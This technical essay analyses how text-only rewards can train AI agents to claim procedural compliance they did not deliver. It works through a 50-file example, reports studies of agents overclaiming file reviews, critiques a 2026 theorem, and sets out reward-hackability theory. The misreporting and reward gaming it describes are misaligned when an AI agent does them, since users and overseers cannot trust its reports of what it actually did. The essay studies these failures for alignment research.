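# When a reward on an agent's text misses what the user wanted done

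## What the reward sees and what the user cares about

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can open files, run code or change records in a database as well as write text. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. A scoring rule can only use the information its designers supply. If they supply only the agent's closing answer, the agent's earlier actions affect the reward only through the text of that answer, though the user may care a good deal about those actions. A small body of theory addresses how badly training can go wrong because of this mismatch, and what assumptions are needed to prove that it will.

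### Fifty files

A user asks an agent to open 50 files one at a time and check them. The agent has one tool that opens a single file and another, the batch call, that processes all 50 at once and returns a summary. It can end its response with "I read each file" whichever tool it uses. The example adapts one from *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), in which an auditor gives this instruction and the assistant agrees, then makes a single batch call. Shin's assistant makes a promise before the work, whereas this agent reports on the work afterward, in the text that a rater would score.

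Such false reports are common in tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks small enough for each model to take in whole, then compared the agents' reports with their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled the user by either claiming a full review or failing to mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues checked whether the agent read the files at all, not whether it read them one at a time, so their result shows that such a false report is realistic but doesn't measure how often agents swap one tool for another.

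The final message, written *y*, is the text that the agent shows the user or a rater. An action is something the agent does in its environment, such as one file read or the batch call in the example, and *a* is the whole sequence of actions in a run. A language model also writes its tool calls as text, which other software parses and executes, but these calls are not part of *y*. That software records the calls in a tool-call log. Because the model does not write the log, an auditor can check the message against it.

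A text-only reward *R*(*y*) is a training score computed from the final message *y* alone. In this example, it is 1 if the message claims that the agent followed the procedure (such as "I read each file") and 0 otherwise. User utility, *U*, measures how good the run is for the user. Here it is 1 if the agent opened the files one at a time and 0 if it made the batch call. A real user would also care about what the agent found and whether its report was true, but the example omits both to keep the arithmetic short.

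The example is a problem only if the user cares how the agent finds the errors. If the user only wants them found, *U* does not depend on the choice of tool. Shin argues that in auditing, medicine and law, the procedure is often itself a professional or legal requirement. This is true of only some tasks, and the theory applies only to those.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses messages and actions, given as probabilities. The most important one here is the policy of the reference model, the model from which reward training starts and from which a penalty discourages departure. Suppose the reference model claims compliance in half its runs. It complies in 60% of the runs with the claim and in 20% of the runs without it. (The figures are invented.) As shares of all runs:

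| | Opens files one at a time | Makes the batch call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims compliance | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Makes no such claim | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The compliance gap is the share of runs that claim to follow the user's procedure minus the share that follow it, here 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points. It also equals the share of runs with a false claim (20% in the table) minus the share that comply without mentioning it (10%). A model with 30% of its runs in each of these groups would have a gap of zero, so a small gap is weak evidence of honest reporting. The claim still carries some information, since runs in the table that contain it are three times as likely to comply as runs that don't.

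### From comparisons to a reward

Text-only rewards often come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a neural network that maps the prompt and the answer to a single number. The usual fit, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in detail, uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where *r* is the score and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If raters choose the message with the claim over the message without it in 73 comparisons out of 100, the fit places the two scores about 1 apart. Only the difference matters, because adding ten to every score would predict the same choices. Training then adjusts the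 policy to raise its expected score, usually minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

A developer using this recipe could show raters the log as well as the final message, but raters often see less than the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages ChatGPT read. The paper models a rater who forms a belief about what happened from what they observe, then gives the run the value they would expect under that belief. Two runs that look the same therefore get the same value. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and when the same run always produces the same observations, a policy is optimal under RLHF if it maximises how good its runs look to the rater. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages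 from a failed installation. They leave out cases like the 50 files, where the agent itself tells the rater how the work went, but their model can cover these if the agent's message is counted as part of what the rater observes.

A rater who knew the table would make no error on average. They would value a run with the claim at 0.6 and a run without it at 0.2, so the reference model's expected score would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is its rate of compliance. Lang and colleagues note that this holds in general for a rater who knows the policy precisely and reasons perfectly, an assumption they call unrealistic. A second difficulty is that the 0.6 describes the reference model, and training changes the policy. If the agent later makes the claim in every run and complies in none, a reward model fitted to the old comparisons still scores each message at 0.6.

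### Three statements about a text-only reward

Under the careful policy, the agent always opens the files one at a time, while under the shortcut policy, it always makes the batch call. It always claims compliance under both, so both have an expected reward of 1, the highest possible. User utility is 1 under the careful policy and 0 under the shortcut policy, and the compliance gaps are 0 and 100 points, respectively. These are equally rewarded policies, meaning that they have the same expected reward, so the reward can't be used to rank them. The same is true of every other policy that always claims compliance, whatever the agent does with the files.

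*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a different property, hackability. A pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. If the second function is user utility *U*, a reward is hackable when some change of policy raises the reward and lowers *U*. In the example, moving from the reference model to the shortcut policy raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1 and lowers utility from 0.4 to 0, so the text-only reward *R* is hackable. Comparing only the careful and shortcut policies would not show this, because both get the same reward. Hackability also depends on which policies are allowed. If the only ones were the reference model and the careful policy, reward and utility would rise together, and the same *R* would be unhackable.

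With these terms it is possible to pull apart three statements that are easy to run together.

*Two different runs can earn the same reward.* This happens whenever *R* depends on *y* alone and the same message can follow different actions. For example, one run makes 50 single reads and another makes a batch call, but both end in "I read each file" and both earn 1. This is true regardless of how the agent is trained and whether the user prefers one run to the other.

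*Some reward-maximising policy is bad for the user.* This statement requires *U* to differ between the runs. It also requires that the bad actions can accompany a message that earns the highest reward, and this second condition can fail. Suppose "I read each file" earns the highest reward, but the software lets the agent send it only after 50 single reads. Two runs that end in "I did not finish" still earn the same reward, even if the agent opened 40 files in one and none in the other. Yet every policy that maximises the reward now complies in every run. The effect is weaker when the highest reward goes to an answer the agent could hardly know without reading the files. Where nothing ties the best message to the right actions, the shortcut policy and the careful one both maximise the reward. The statement therefore establishes that a bad maximiser exists, but not how many good ones there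 are.

*Training will produce such a policy.* Showing this requires an account of where training starts, how it searches, when it stops, and what decides between policies with equal rewards. Penalising each tool call favours the shortcut policy, while starting from many demonstrations of careful file reading may favour the other. Training may also stop well before it reaches a policy that maximises the reward, for example at one that makes the claim in nine runs out of ten. Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about the path that optimisation takes, because they consider optimisation in deep reinforcement learning poorly understood. They ask only whether a harmful improvement in the reward exists. Shin, by contrast, states a theorem that there is a positive compliance gap after training, and so has to justify the extra assumptions.

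### Text-only rewards and outcome rewards

Some agents in current research are trained with a reward based on the text they write. *Step-DeepResearch* is a system that searches the web and writes reports. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a judge scores the finished report against a rubric, and the scores become the reward. In *DeepResearcher* (2025), the reward is the word overlap between the agent's short answer and a reference answer, or −1 if the format is wrong. A reference answer makes bluffing harder, because a wrong answer scores low however confident its wording. But a right answer gets the same reward whether the agent looked it up or recalled it.

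An outcome reward tests the state of the environment after the agent has acted. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement for coding agents, in which the final patch either passes or fails the test suite. In the running example, suppose the user also wants a corrected copy of each file, and a script checks the copies. An agent that changes nothing and writes "I corrected every file" now gets no reward. Because the reward depends on some effects of the actions, a theorem that assumes a reward on *y* alone does not cover it. But an agent that corrects all 50 files through the batch call still passes, as does one that opens each file individually. If *e*(*a*) is the part of the final state that the test examines, two runs with the same *e*(*a*) get the same outcome reward, and *e*(*a*) may contain no information about whether the agent followed the user's instruction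 about procedure.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe a case from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that scores the final state of the database together with the agent's final communication. A customer with seven flight reservations asks the agent to find and cancel duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and gets the full score of 1.0. But it repeatedly writes to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which its instructions forbid, and it never looks the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. The first breach is stronger evidence against the agent, because the confirmation step was not in its instructions but in a plan that Sharma and colleagues had a language model derive from the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a completed task that involved violations a production system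 would have to reject.

A reward can also ignore the route by design. *TIER* (2026) proposes a reward that gives every valid, successful sequence of tool calls the same maximum, because rewarding imitation of one reference sequence would penalise other orderings that work equally well. That is sensible when the user doesn't care about the route, but the user with 50 files does, and the reward has to score the actions for that preference to count in training. *AgentLTL* (2026) does this with the reward 0.5*C* + 0.25*Acc* + 0.25*R*_dist, where *C* measures whether the tool calls comply with a formal specification, *Acc* scores the answer, and *R*_dist measures how close the calls come to a model sequence. If the specification required 50 single reads, the shortcut policy would lose some or all of the *C* term, regardless of what it wrote in its final message.

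## The 2026 theorem on text-only reward and what its proof establishes

In Theorem 1, Shin tries to prove the strongest of these statements, that training on a text-only reward will leave agents claiming more compliance than they deliver. Shin correctly notes in the proof that an agent can change its actions, keep its message the same and earn the same reward. But the formal model does not allow this, and the final inequality depends on premises introduced only in the last step. A corrected version is short and easy to prove, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

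### Two forms of the theorem

In the main text, Shin considers a policy trained on a reward *R*(*y*), and a user whose utility *U* depends on the agent's behaviour. The theorem states that if behaviour varies under any policy π* that maximises expected reward, some other policy π† has the same expected reward and a higher expected utility (the existence claim). From this, Shin infers that the compliance gap is positive "in expectation across deployments" (the gap claim).

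The appendix restates the theorem with three numbered assumptions:

- A1: user utility depends on the agent's behaviour, and on the text only through that behaviour.
- A2: the reward depends only on the text.
- A3: for every policy that maximises the reward, behaviour has positive variance given the text.

In the appendix, the theorem's conclusion is only the gap claim, and the existence claim becomes a step in the proof. The appendix also restricts the conclusion to a maximiser "selected by preference-gradient dynamics that reward verbal helpfulness", which adds an assumption about training without making it explicit.

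Behaviour, which Shin writes *b*, corresponds to the run's sequence of actions, *a*. A sequence of tool calls has no variance in the numerical sense, so A3 has to mean that more than one sequence can occur with the same text. An important difference is that the main text requires this variation only of the policy under discussion, while A3 requires it of all reward-maximising policies at once.

Shin acknowledges that A1 is stricter than the argument requires. Utility may also depend on the text, as long as it has a separate additive part that depends on behaviour. Even this weaker assumption excludes a user who wants truthful reports, because the truth of "I read each file" depends on the message and the actions together. A2 is the definition of a text-only reward.

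### The proof in four steps

Step 1 is an argument by contradiction that *R* is hackable relative to *U*. If it were not, a policy with a higher reward would never have a lower utility. Shin treats this as equivalent to utility being a non-decreasing function of reward. Since reward depends only on the text, utility would then also depend only on the text. This contradicts A3, under which the same text occurs with different behaviours that the user values differently.

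Step 2 concerns the policies that maximise the reward. Such a policy sends only messages with the highest score. By A3, behaviour and utility still vary among the runs that end in those messages.

In Step 3, Shin keeps the messages and replaces the behaviour with the best behaviour that can accompany them. The resulting policy earns the same reward and is better for the user.

Step 4 then derives the compliance gap. Promises to follow a procedure sound helpful, so training pushes the share of runs with such promises towards 100%. Meanwhile, the agent shifts to whatever behaviour takes the least effort, such as making a batch call. It therefore promises to follow the procedure more often than it actually does.

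Neither Step 2 nor Step 3 uses the result of Step 1, although Shin presents Step 2 as a consequence of hackability. An error in Step 1 would therefore not affect the construction in Step 3, which has a different problem.

### A policy that chooses only its text

In Shin's notation, a policy takes a prompt and gives probabilities over texts. Behaviour is a function *b*(*y*, *h*) of the text *y* and the environment *h*, which covers the available tools, the state of the files and the surrounding system. The policy therefore chooses only the text. Two policies that produce the same texts with the same probabilities also produce the same behaviour and have the same utility. Step 3 requires two policies with the same texts but different behaviour, and no such policies exist in this model.

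A small example shows that the failure is more than a matter of notation. Return to the reference model that complied in 60% of the runs with a claim and 20% of the runs without one. To fit it into Shin's model, suppose that environments come in three kinds:

| Share of environments | Behaviour with the claim | Behaviour without the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Single reads | Single reads |
| 40% | Single reads | Batch call |
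| 40% | Batch call | Batch call |

The environment now fixes the compliance rates at 60% and 20%, and no policy can change them. A policy that makes the claim in a share *p* of its runs has an expected reward of *p* and an expected utility of 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.4*p*.

All three assumptions hold. Utility depends only on behaviour, and reward depends only on the message. The one policy that maximises the reward always makes the claim, and its behaviour varies, with single reads in 60% of runs and a batch call in 40%. The existence claim is false because no second policy has a reward of 1. The conclusion of Step 1 is also false. Every increase in reward raises utility, so the reward is not hackable, and maximising it also maximises this user's utility.

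The existence claim can still hold in Shin's model for a different reason. If two messages share the highest reward and lead to different behaviour, a policy can switch from one to the other. But A1 to A3 don't guarantee that such a pair exists.

Counting the tool calls as part of *y* does not rescue the model, even though a language model writes them as text. Including them would make sense of *b*(*y*, *h*), because the calls and the environment together determine what happens. But a reward on *y* could then depend on the calls, so A2 would no longer describe a reward that ignores behaviour. Shin also justifies A3 on the grounds that the sentence "I will read each file individually" can go with either 50 single reads or a batch call, which is true only if *y* excludes the calls. If *y* excludes them, the agent still has to choose its calls after the text and the environment are settled,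 and the model needs a separate variable for that choice.

### The variation that A3 requires

Suppose a policy chooses both the message and the actions. Step 3 now works, but A3 fails. The policy that Step 3 constructs always takes the best available action, yet it also maximises the reward, so A3 requires its behaviour to vary. With the 50 files, this is the careful policy, which has a utility of 1, the highest possible. If it satisfied the theorem's condition, the existence claim would imply that another policy has a utility above 1, which is impossible.

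Even if the careful policy opened the files in a different order each time, it would still violate A3 as Step 2 uses it. Its behaviour would vary, which satisfies the wording of A3, but Step 2 requires variation in *utility*, and this user doesn't care about the order. Any version of A3 strong enough for Step 2 excludes the policy built in Step 3. So either the careful policy is available, in which case A3 is false and the appendix theorem doesn't apply, or it is unavailable and Step 3 cannot produce it.

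Shin calls A3 mild because it only requires that the text not determine the behaviour. But A3 as written concerns the actions a particular policy does take, not the actions that could accompany a message. The shortcut policy, for example, could have sent the same message after 50 single reads, but it never makes those reads. Because its behaviour never varies, neither form of the existence claim covers it, even though it is the agent *The Compliance Gap* is about.

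The experiments fit the shortcut policy better than they fit A3. With the default wording of the request, none of the six models complied in any of 60 runs. This doesn't rule out occasional compliance, because each model had only ten of these runs, and a model that complied a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. But the data contain no variation in compliance, and after a further test at several sampling temperatures, Shin describes the behaviour as a "structural default, not stochastic".

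Under A3, every maximiser varies in how it acts on a given request. As support, Shin cites a test in which people who read only the agents' text could not tell the compliant sessions from the others. But the sessions came from a mix of models, tasks and instructions. In such a mix, text can be a poor guide to behaviour even if each model always acts the same way on a given request, so the test is weak evidence that any single policy varies.

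### Ties in Step 1

Step 1 contains an error that would remain even in a better model. The error becomes clear if we add a candid policy, under which the agent makes the batch call and reports that it did so.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected utility | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: claims compliance, opens files singly | 1 | 1 | 0 points |
| Shortcut: claims compliance, makes the batch call | 1 | 0 | 100 points |
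| Candid: reports the batch call it made | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

If these are the only policies, the reward is not hackable. It rises only when the agent moves from the candid policy to one of the others, and neither move lowers utility. Yet utility is not a function of reward, because the careful and shortcut policies have the same reward but different utilities. A reward can therefore be unhackable without utility being a function of it, although Shin treats these two properties as equivalent.

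A constant reward is a simpler example of the same point. If raters give every message a 1, every policy gets the same reward, so the reward can't be hacked, even though utility still varies from 0 to 1. Skalse and colleagues, whose definition of hackability Shin borrows, state that a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward function. They also note that two policies can tie on one reward function in an unhackable pair and differ on the other.

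Step 1 also treats a claim about policies as if it applied to single runs. In that step, "utility is a function of reward" refers to the expected values of policies, but the contradiction comes from comparing individual runs that share a message. In the example with three kinds of environment, a policy's expected utility is exactly 0.2 + 0.4 times its expected reward, while single runs with the same message have utilities of 0 and 1, so the rule can hold for expected values and fail for individual runs without contradiction.

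Most of Step 1's conclusion can be recovered if the agent can choose its actions freely and mix policies at random. An agent that follows the careful policy in 90% of runs and the candid policy in the rest has a reward and a utility of 0.9. Switching to the shortcut policy raises the reward to 1 and lowers utility to 0, so the reward is hackable. This is an instance of a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, that two reward functions are hackable if neither is constant and they do not rank all policies alike. A constant reward remains an exception. Every policy maximises it, including the shortcut policy, so a reward can be unhackable and still give the user no protection.

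### From lost utility to a compliance gap

Even if Steps 1 to 3 were sound, they would show only that a reward maximiser can leave the user worse off than necessary. The gap claim is about the difference between how often the agent says it complied and how often it did.

An agent can fail the user even when there is no gap. If raters valued candour and gave the highest reward to "I used the batch tool", the candid policy would maximise the reward, with utility and gap both at 0. The gap can also widen while the user benefits. In the example with three kinds of environment, increasing the share of claims from 50% to 100% raises utility from 0.4 to 0.6 and widens the gap from 10 points to 40.

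Step 4 gets from one to the other by adding two premises, one about messages and one about actions. The premise about messages is that the reward favours claims of compliance so strongly that nearly every run contains one. This is plausible for many raters but doesn't follow from A2, which allows any reward on text. Raters might prefer a message that lists the errors in the files without saying how the agent found them, and an agent trained on their judgments could stop mentioning procedure altogether. If it still opened the files one at a time in half its runs, its compliance gap would be −50 points.

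Shin assumes that the agent acts in whatever way takes the least effort, but *R*(*y*) has no term for effort. A preference for the batch call has to come from something else, such as a penalty for each tool call or a limit on run length, and Shin's assumptions include neither.

The last step of the proof is arithmetic. If at least 98% of runs claim compliance and at most 90% comply, the gap is at least 8 percentage points. The hard part is justifying the upper limit on compliance. Reading A3 to mean that no reward-maximising policy always complies would assume that full compliance is incompatible with the highest reward, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to establish. Under that reading, adding the premise that every reward-maximising policy always claims compliance would be enough to make the gap positive, without using hackability, utility or cost.

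The phrase "in expectation across deployments" could be read more charitably as an average over the different policies that training might produce. The average gap is then positive if all of these policies always claim compliance and there is some chance of getting one that doesn't always comply. However, an agent that takes the shortcut only once in a thousand runs is enough to make the gap positive, and the result still depends on a premise about which policies training can produce.

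In discussing the results, Shin concedes that "level-set freedom alone does not select which behavior the model adopts," where the level set is the collection of policies with equal reward. Shin explains the selection with two other influences. Models learn to rank the developer's or operator's instructions above the user's, and the batch tool gives them an easy shortcut. On this account, no single influence is enough to produce a gap of 100 points. This position is more defensible than the theorem, but it makes a reward that ignores actions only one of several conditions that jointly produce the gap.

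Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, also argue for a kind of inevitability, but they list such premises as axioms. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They also assume that its choices respond partly to the evaluation and partly to what the user wants. Effort spent reading files one by one then can't go into improving the message, which gives the agent a reason to neglect the files, whereas an agent without a fixed budget could do both. Step 4 relies on a tradeoff of this kind, but the theorem's assumptions don't include one.

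### A version that can be proved

The correct idea in Step 3 becomes a valid proposition once the policy chooses actions as well as messages. For a given prompt, let π(*y*, *a*) be the probability that a run under policy π consists of the actions *a* and the message *y*. Let *A*(*y*) be the set of action sequences the agent can combine with *y*. The reward is *R*(*y*), and the utility is *U*(*y*, *a*), which may depend on *y* and *a* in any way. For simplicity, assume there are finitely many possible messages and action sequences, as there are when software caps the length of a run.

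The proposition requires one condition, called the replacement condition, on what the agent can do. Let *f* be any rule that replaces the actions *a* in a run with some *f*(*y*, *a*) from *A*(*y*). For every policy the agent can follow, it must also be able to follow the policy that sends the same messages with the same probabilities but performs the replacement actions.

*Proposition.* Suppose that the replacement condition holds and that, with positive probability, a policy π produces a pair (*y*, *a*) for which some *a*′ in *A*(*y*) satisfies *U*(*y*, *a*′) > *U*(*y*, *a*). Then another available policy π′ has the same expected reward as π and a higher expected utility. If π maximises expected reward, so does π′.

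*Proof.* For each pair (*y*, *a*), let *f*(*y*, *a*) be the sequence in *A*(*y*) with the highest utility, or *a* itself if no sequence does better. By the replacement condition, the agent can follow the policy π′ that sends the same messages as π and performs *f*(*y*, *a*) in place of *a*. Each message has the same probability under both policies, and the reward depends only on the message, so the expected rewards are equal. The expected utility of π′ minus that of π is

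Σ π(*y*, *a*) [*U*(*y*, *f*(*y*, *a*)) − *U*(*y*, *a*)],

where the sum runs over all pairs. No term is negative, by the choice of *f*. At least one is positive, because π sometimes produces a pair with a better alternative. The sum is therefore positive. Finally, if π has the highest possible expected reward, then π′ has it too, because the two are equal. ∎

For the reference model in the table of claims and compliance, the replacement turns every batch call into 50 single reads and leaves the messages unchanged. The expected reward stays at 0.5, while utility rises from 0.4 to 1.

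The proof does not require the actions of π to vary. A policy that takes the same bad action every time qualifies, so the proposition covers the shortcut policy, which Shin's existence claim leaves out. It also covers policies that don't maximise the reward. This is useful in practice because a language model normally gives every possible message at least a tiny probability, and so may approach the maximum without reaching it. The proposition also allows for a user who cares whether the report is true. Replacing a batch call with single reads makes "I read each file" true, which is a further gain for such a user. The same replacement would make "I used the batch tool" false, and the rule *f* makes the replacement only if the user would still be better off overall.

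The argument also runs in reverse. Replacing each action sequence by the *worst* one available gives a policy with the same reward and the lowest utility compatible with those messages. By choosing at random between the best and worst replacements, the agent can reach every utility in between. For given message probabilities, the width of this range is the expected value, over messages, of

max *U*(*y*, *a*) − min *U*(*y*, *a*),

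where the maximum and minimum run over the sequences in *A*(*y*). This is how much of the user's utility the messages, and therefore any reward on them, leave undetermined. For the reference model's messages, utility could be anything from 0 to 1.

The replacement condition doesn't always hold, and it is easier to satisfy in one direction than in the other. An agent that has read every file can usually write whatever the agent with the batch summary would have written, unless it runs out of time or memory before the fiftieth file. An agent that has seen only the summary can't always write what a careful reader would. If the message has to quote the last line of each file and the summary omits those lines, the batch call is no longer in *A*(*y*), apart from lucky guesses, and the lower end of the range rises. The software check described earlier, which blocks the message "I read each file"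 until the agent has made 50 single reads, reduces the range to a single point for any policy that always sends that message. A policy that sends it in only half its runs, and is unconstrained in the rest, has a range from 0.5 to 1.

The proposition shows that some reward-maximising policies are worse than others. An agent that always claims compliance and complies with probability *q* has an expected reward of 1, a utility of *q* and a compliance gap of 1 − *q*. All such agents maximise the reward, and the one with *q* = 1 has no gap. That agent follows the careful policy, which Step 3 constructs for this user. Shin's proof thus contains a counterexample to the gap claim if the claim is about all maximisers. If the claim is about the maximiser that training selects, the proof has to explain why training would select a *q* below 1. The reward cannot explain this because it is the same for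 every *q*.

Under a text-only reward, an agent can therefore make false claims and still earn the maximum, though such an agent isn't inevitable. Skalse and colleagues give a similar caution about their own results, calling hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### What survives of Shin's reply

Shin argues that the gap is structurally inevitable under any preference reward that does not depend on behaviour, so improving RLHF with such a reward will not close it. Only a reward based on observing the process can. Shin also makes the falsifiable prediction that any tool-using assistant will have a positive gap in expectation if it is trained by RLHF, judged only on its text, and given delegation tools but no reward on its behaviour.

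More comparisons, more attentive raters or a larger reward model would change the scores of the messages, but the careful and shortcut policies would still earn equal reward because they send the same messages. A developer who wants the reward itself to favour the careful policy must make it depend on something that differs between the two, most obviously the tool-call log. The message can also work if it has to contain details that only a careful reader would know, but then the two policies no longer send the same messages.

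The claim that only a reward on the process can close the compliance gap is too strong, because the gap depends on what the agent does, and the reward is just one influence on that. Software can withhold the batch tool or block a false claim, and demonstrations before reward training can make careful reading a habit. In some of Shin's own tests, compliance rose with no change to any reward. It went from 0% to 74.7% when the batch tool was unavailable, and reached 30 runs out of 30 after a single corrective prompt. Both results count against the broader claim, but neither refutes the forecast, which is about what assistants do on average when delegation tools are available, not what they do once a user has caught them.

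Shin also predicts that any assistant that closes the gap will, "by Theorem 1", have brought observation of the process back into its reward. This inference depends on the theorem being sound. Without the theorem, the prediction is still an empirical conjecture, but a fair test would require an assistant whose developers are known to have used no reward on actions, and outsiders can seldom establish that for a commercial model.

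A reward on the process is not enough either. The coding-agent system of Han and colleagues includes a model that scores the whole completed run against a rubric. The score is Σ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ, where *q*ₖ is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the run meets criterion *k* and *w*ₖ is that criterion's weight. Such a score can differ between two runs that end in the same test result, so A2 fails and the tie need not arise. For the 50 files, a criterion of "opens each file individually" with a weight of 0.3 would put the careful policy 0.3 ahead, other things being equal. Without that criterion, a rubric that gave economical use of tools a weight of 0.2 could put the shortcut policy ahead.

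That second rubric is plausible. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training models on reasoning problems, addresses a complaint much like Shin's, that a reward on the final answer cannot distinguish a clean correct solution from a redundant or partly flawed one. It gives wrong answers 0 and uses a language model to judge the steps behind right ones, on criteria that include conciseness and the proportion of low-value steps. These criteria are sensible for a chain of reasoning, but a judge that applied them to the 50 files might well score the agent that opened every file as instructed below the one that made a single batch call.

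## When raising the text reward lowers user utility

A reward is more dangerous when it scores a policy that is worse for the user above a better one than when it scores the two equally, because the higher score pushes training towards the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any imperfect reward can be hacked in this way unless something limits the policies an agent can follow.

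### Reversals and ties

Let *J*ᴿ(π) be the expected reward of a policy π and *J*ᵁ(π) its expected utility. Skalse and colleagues define four terms, each relative to an environment and a set of policies Π:

- *R* and *U* are **hackable** if Π contains policies π and π′ with *J*ᴿ(π) < *J*ᴿ(π′) and *J*ᵁ(π) > *J*ᵁ(π′). Otherwise they are unhackable.
- *R* is **trivial** if all policies in Π have the same expected reward.
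- *R* and *U* are **equivalent** if they rank the policies in Π in the same order, including ties.
- *R* is a **simplification** of *U* if it only erases distinctions. Whenever *J*ᵁ(π) < *J*ᵁ(π′), *J*ᴿ(π) ≤ *J*ᴿ(π′). Policies that tie on *U* also tie on *R*, and at least one pair ties on *R* but not on *U*.

A reversal appears in the 50-file example if we add a quiet policy, under which the agent opens the files one at a time but never says so.

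| Policy | Claims compliance | Complies | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Always | Always | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | Always | Never | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet | Never | Always | 0 | 1 |
| Candid | Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

These four policies form six pairs. The careful policy scores higher than the candid one on both reward and utility, and four other pairs tie on one of the two. In the remaining pair, switching from the quiet policy to the shortcut policy raises the reward from 0 to 1 but lowers utility from 1 to 0, so the text-only reward is hackable.

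The careful and shortcut policies earn the same reward, so they don't count as a reversal, although the user loses just as much by moving from the careful policy to the shortcut. The definition compares pairs of policies rather than the policies that maximise each function, although Shin's proof sketch attributes a comparison of the maximising policies to Skalse and colleagues.

A text-only reward leaves out the agent's actions, so it erases some of the distinctions that utility makes. It also adds one, because it gives different rewards to the careful policy and the quiet one, which this user values equally. It is therefore not a simplification of utility in the formal sense.

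### Why a harmful direction exists

The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy produces each outcome. If a run consists of one choice of message and actions, then

*J*ᴿ(π) = Σ π(*y*, *a*) *R*(*y*) and *J*ᵁ(π) = Σ π(*y*, *a*) *U*(*y*, *a*).

Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another therefore changes the reward by the same amount wherever the policy starts, and the same is true of utility.

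List the four outcomes in the order of the table. The rewards are (1, 1, 0, 0) and the utilities are (1, 0, 1, 0). Probabilities always sum to 1, so only differences between outcomes matter, and we can subtract the average from each list:

*r* = (½, ½, −½, −½) and *u* = (½, −½, ½, −½).

The vectors *r* and *u* both have length 1. Their difference, *d* = *r* − *u* = (0, 1, −1, 0), is a direction in which a policy can change. A step along *d* moves probability from quiet compliance to false claims. Reward changes at the rate *r*·*d* = 1 and utility at the rate *u*·*d* = −1.

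The same construction works for any two functions that are not constant. Subtracting each function's average and scaling the resulting vectors to length 1 gives *r* and *u*, whose difference is *d* = *r* − *u*. Then *r*·*d* = 1 − *r*·*u* and *u*·*d* = −(1 − *r*·*u*). Unless *r* and *u* are identical, 1 − *r*·*u* is positive, so moving along *d* raises the first function and lowers the second. If they are identical, the two functions rank all policies alike.

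A policy can move in that direction only if the policies along it are available. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues therefore requires Π to contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is trivial on such a Π, they must be equivalent on it. The set of all policies contains an open set, so on that set a non-trivial reward is safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the user does.

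Agents act in many steps, and the probability of a whole run is not linear in the probabilities of the individual steps. Skalse and colleagues therefore use visit counts, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps possibly discounted. Expected reward is linear in these counts because it is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. They prove that an open set of policies produces an open set of visit counts, so the geometric argument still applies. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. An agent with a capped run length can fit these assumptions if the state includes a record of what it has done so far.

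*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the theorem again without relying on linearity. The proof compares the gradients of the two expected values, which are the directions of steepest increase. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy in the open set, some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction throughout the open set, the two functions rank all policies in Π alike. This version also covers planning with an inaccurate model of the environment, where expected value is not linear in the model's probabilities.

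### When a smaller policy set makes the reward safe

Suppose the agent has only two policies available: the careful one, which claims compliance and complies, and the candid one, which does neither. Reward and utility are both 1 under the careful policy and both 0 under the candid one, so raising the reward also raises utility. This still holds if the agent mixes the two at random, because when it follows the careful policy in a share *p* of its runs, its average reward and utility are both *p*.

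This set of mixtures is infinite but contains no open set. The agent can move back and forth along one line, but the harmful direction *d* points off that line. The reward still doesn't depend directly on the actions, but within this set they can be inferred from the message.

A small set of policies can still be unsafe, however. If the only two policies are the quiet one and the shortcut, every increase in reward harms the user. Safety depends on which combinations of message and actions remain. For an agent that can pair each message with several action sequences, a text-only reward is unhackable only if every run with a higher-scoring message gives the user at least as much utility as any run with a lower-scoring one. If the reward favors "I read each file", the worst run that ends with that message would have to be at least as good for the user as the best run that doesn't.

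Skalse and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that for any reward function *R*₁ on a finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial *R*₂ that is unhackable with respect to *R*₁ but not equivalent to it. The proof changes *R*₁ continuously into −*R*₁, which reverses every ranking. Before the first ranking can reverse, it has to become a tie, and the function at that moment is the required *R*₂, provided it isn't trivial.

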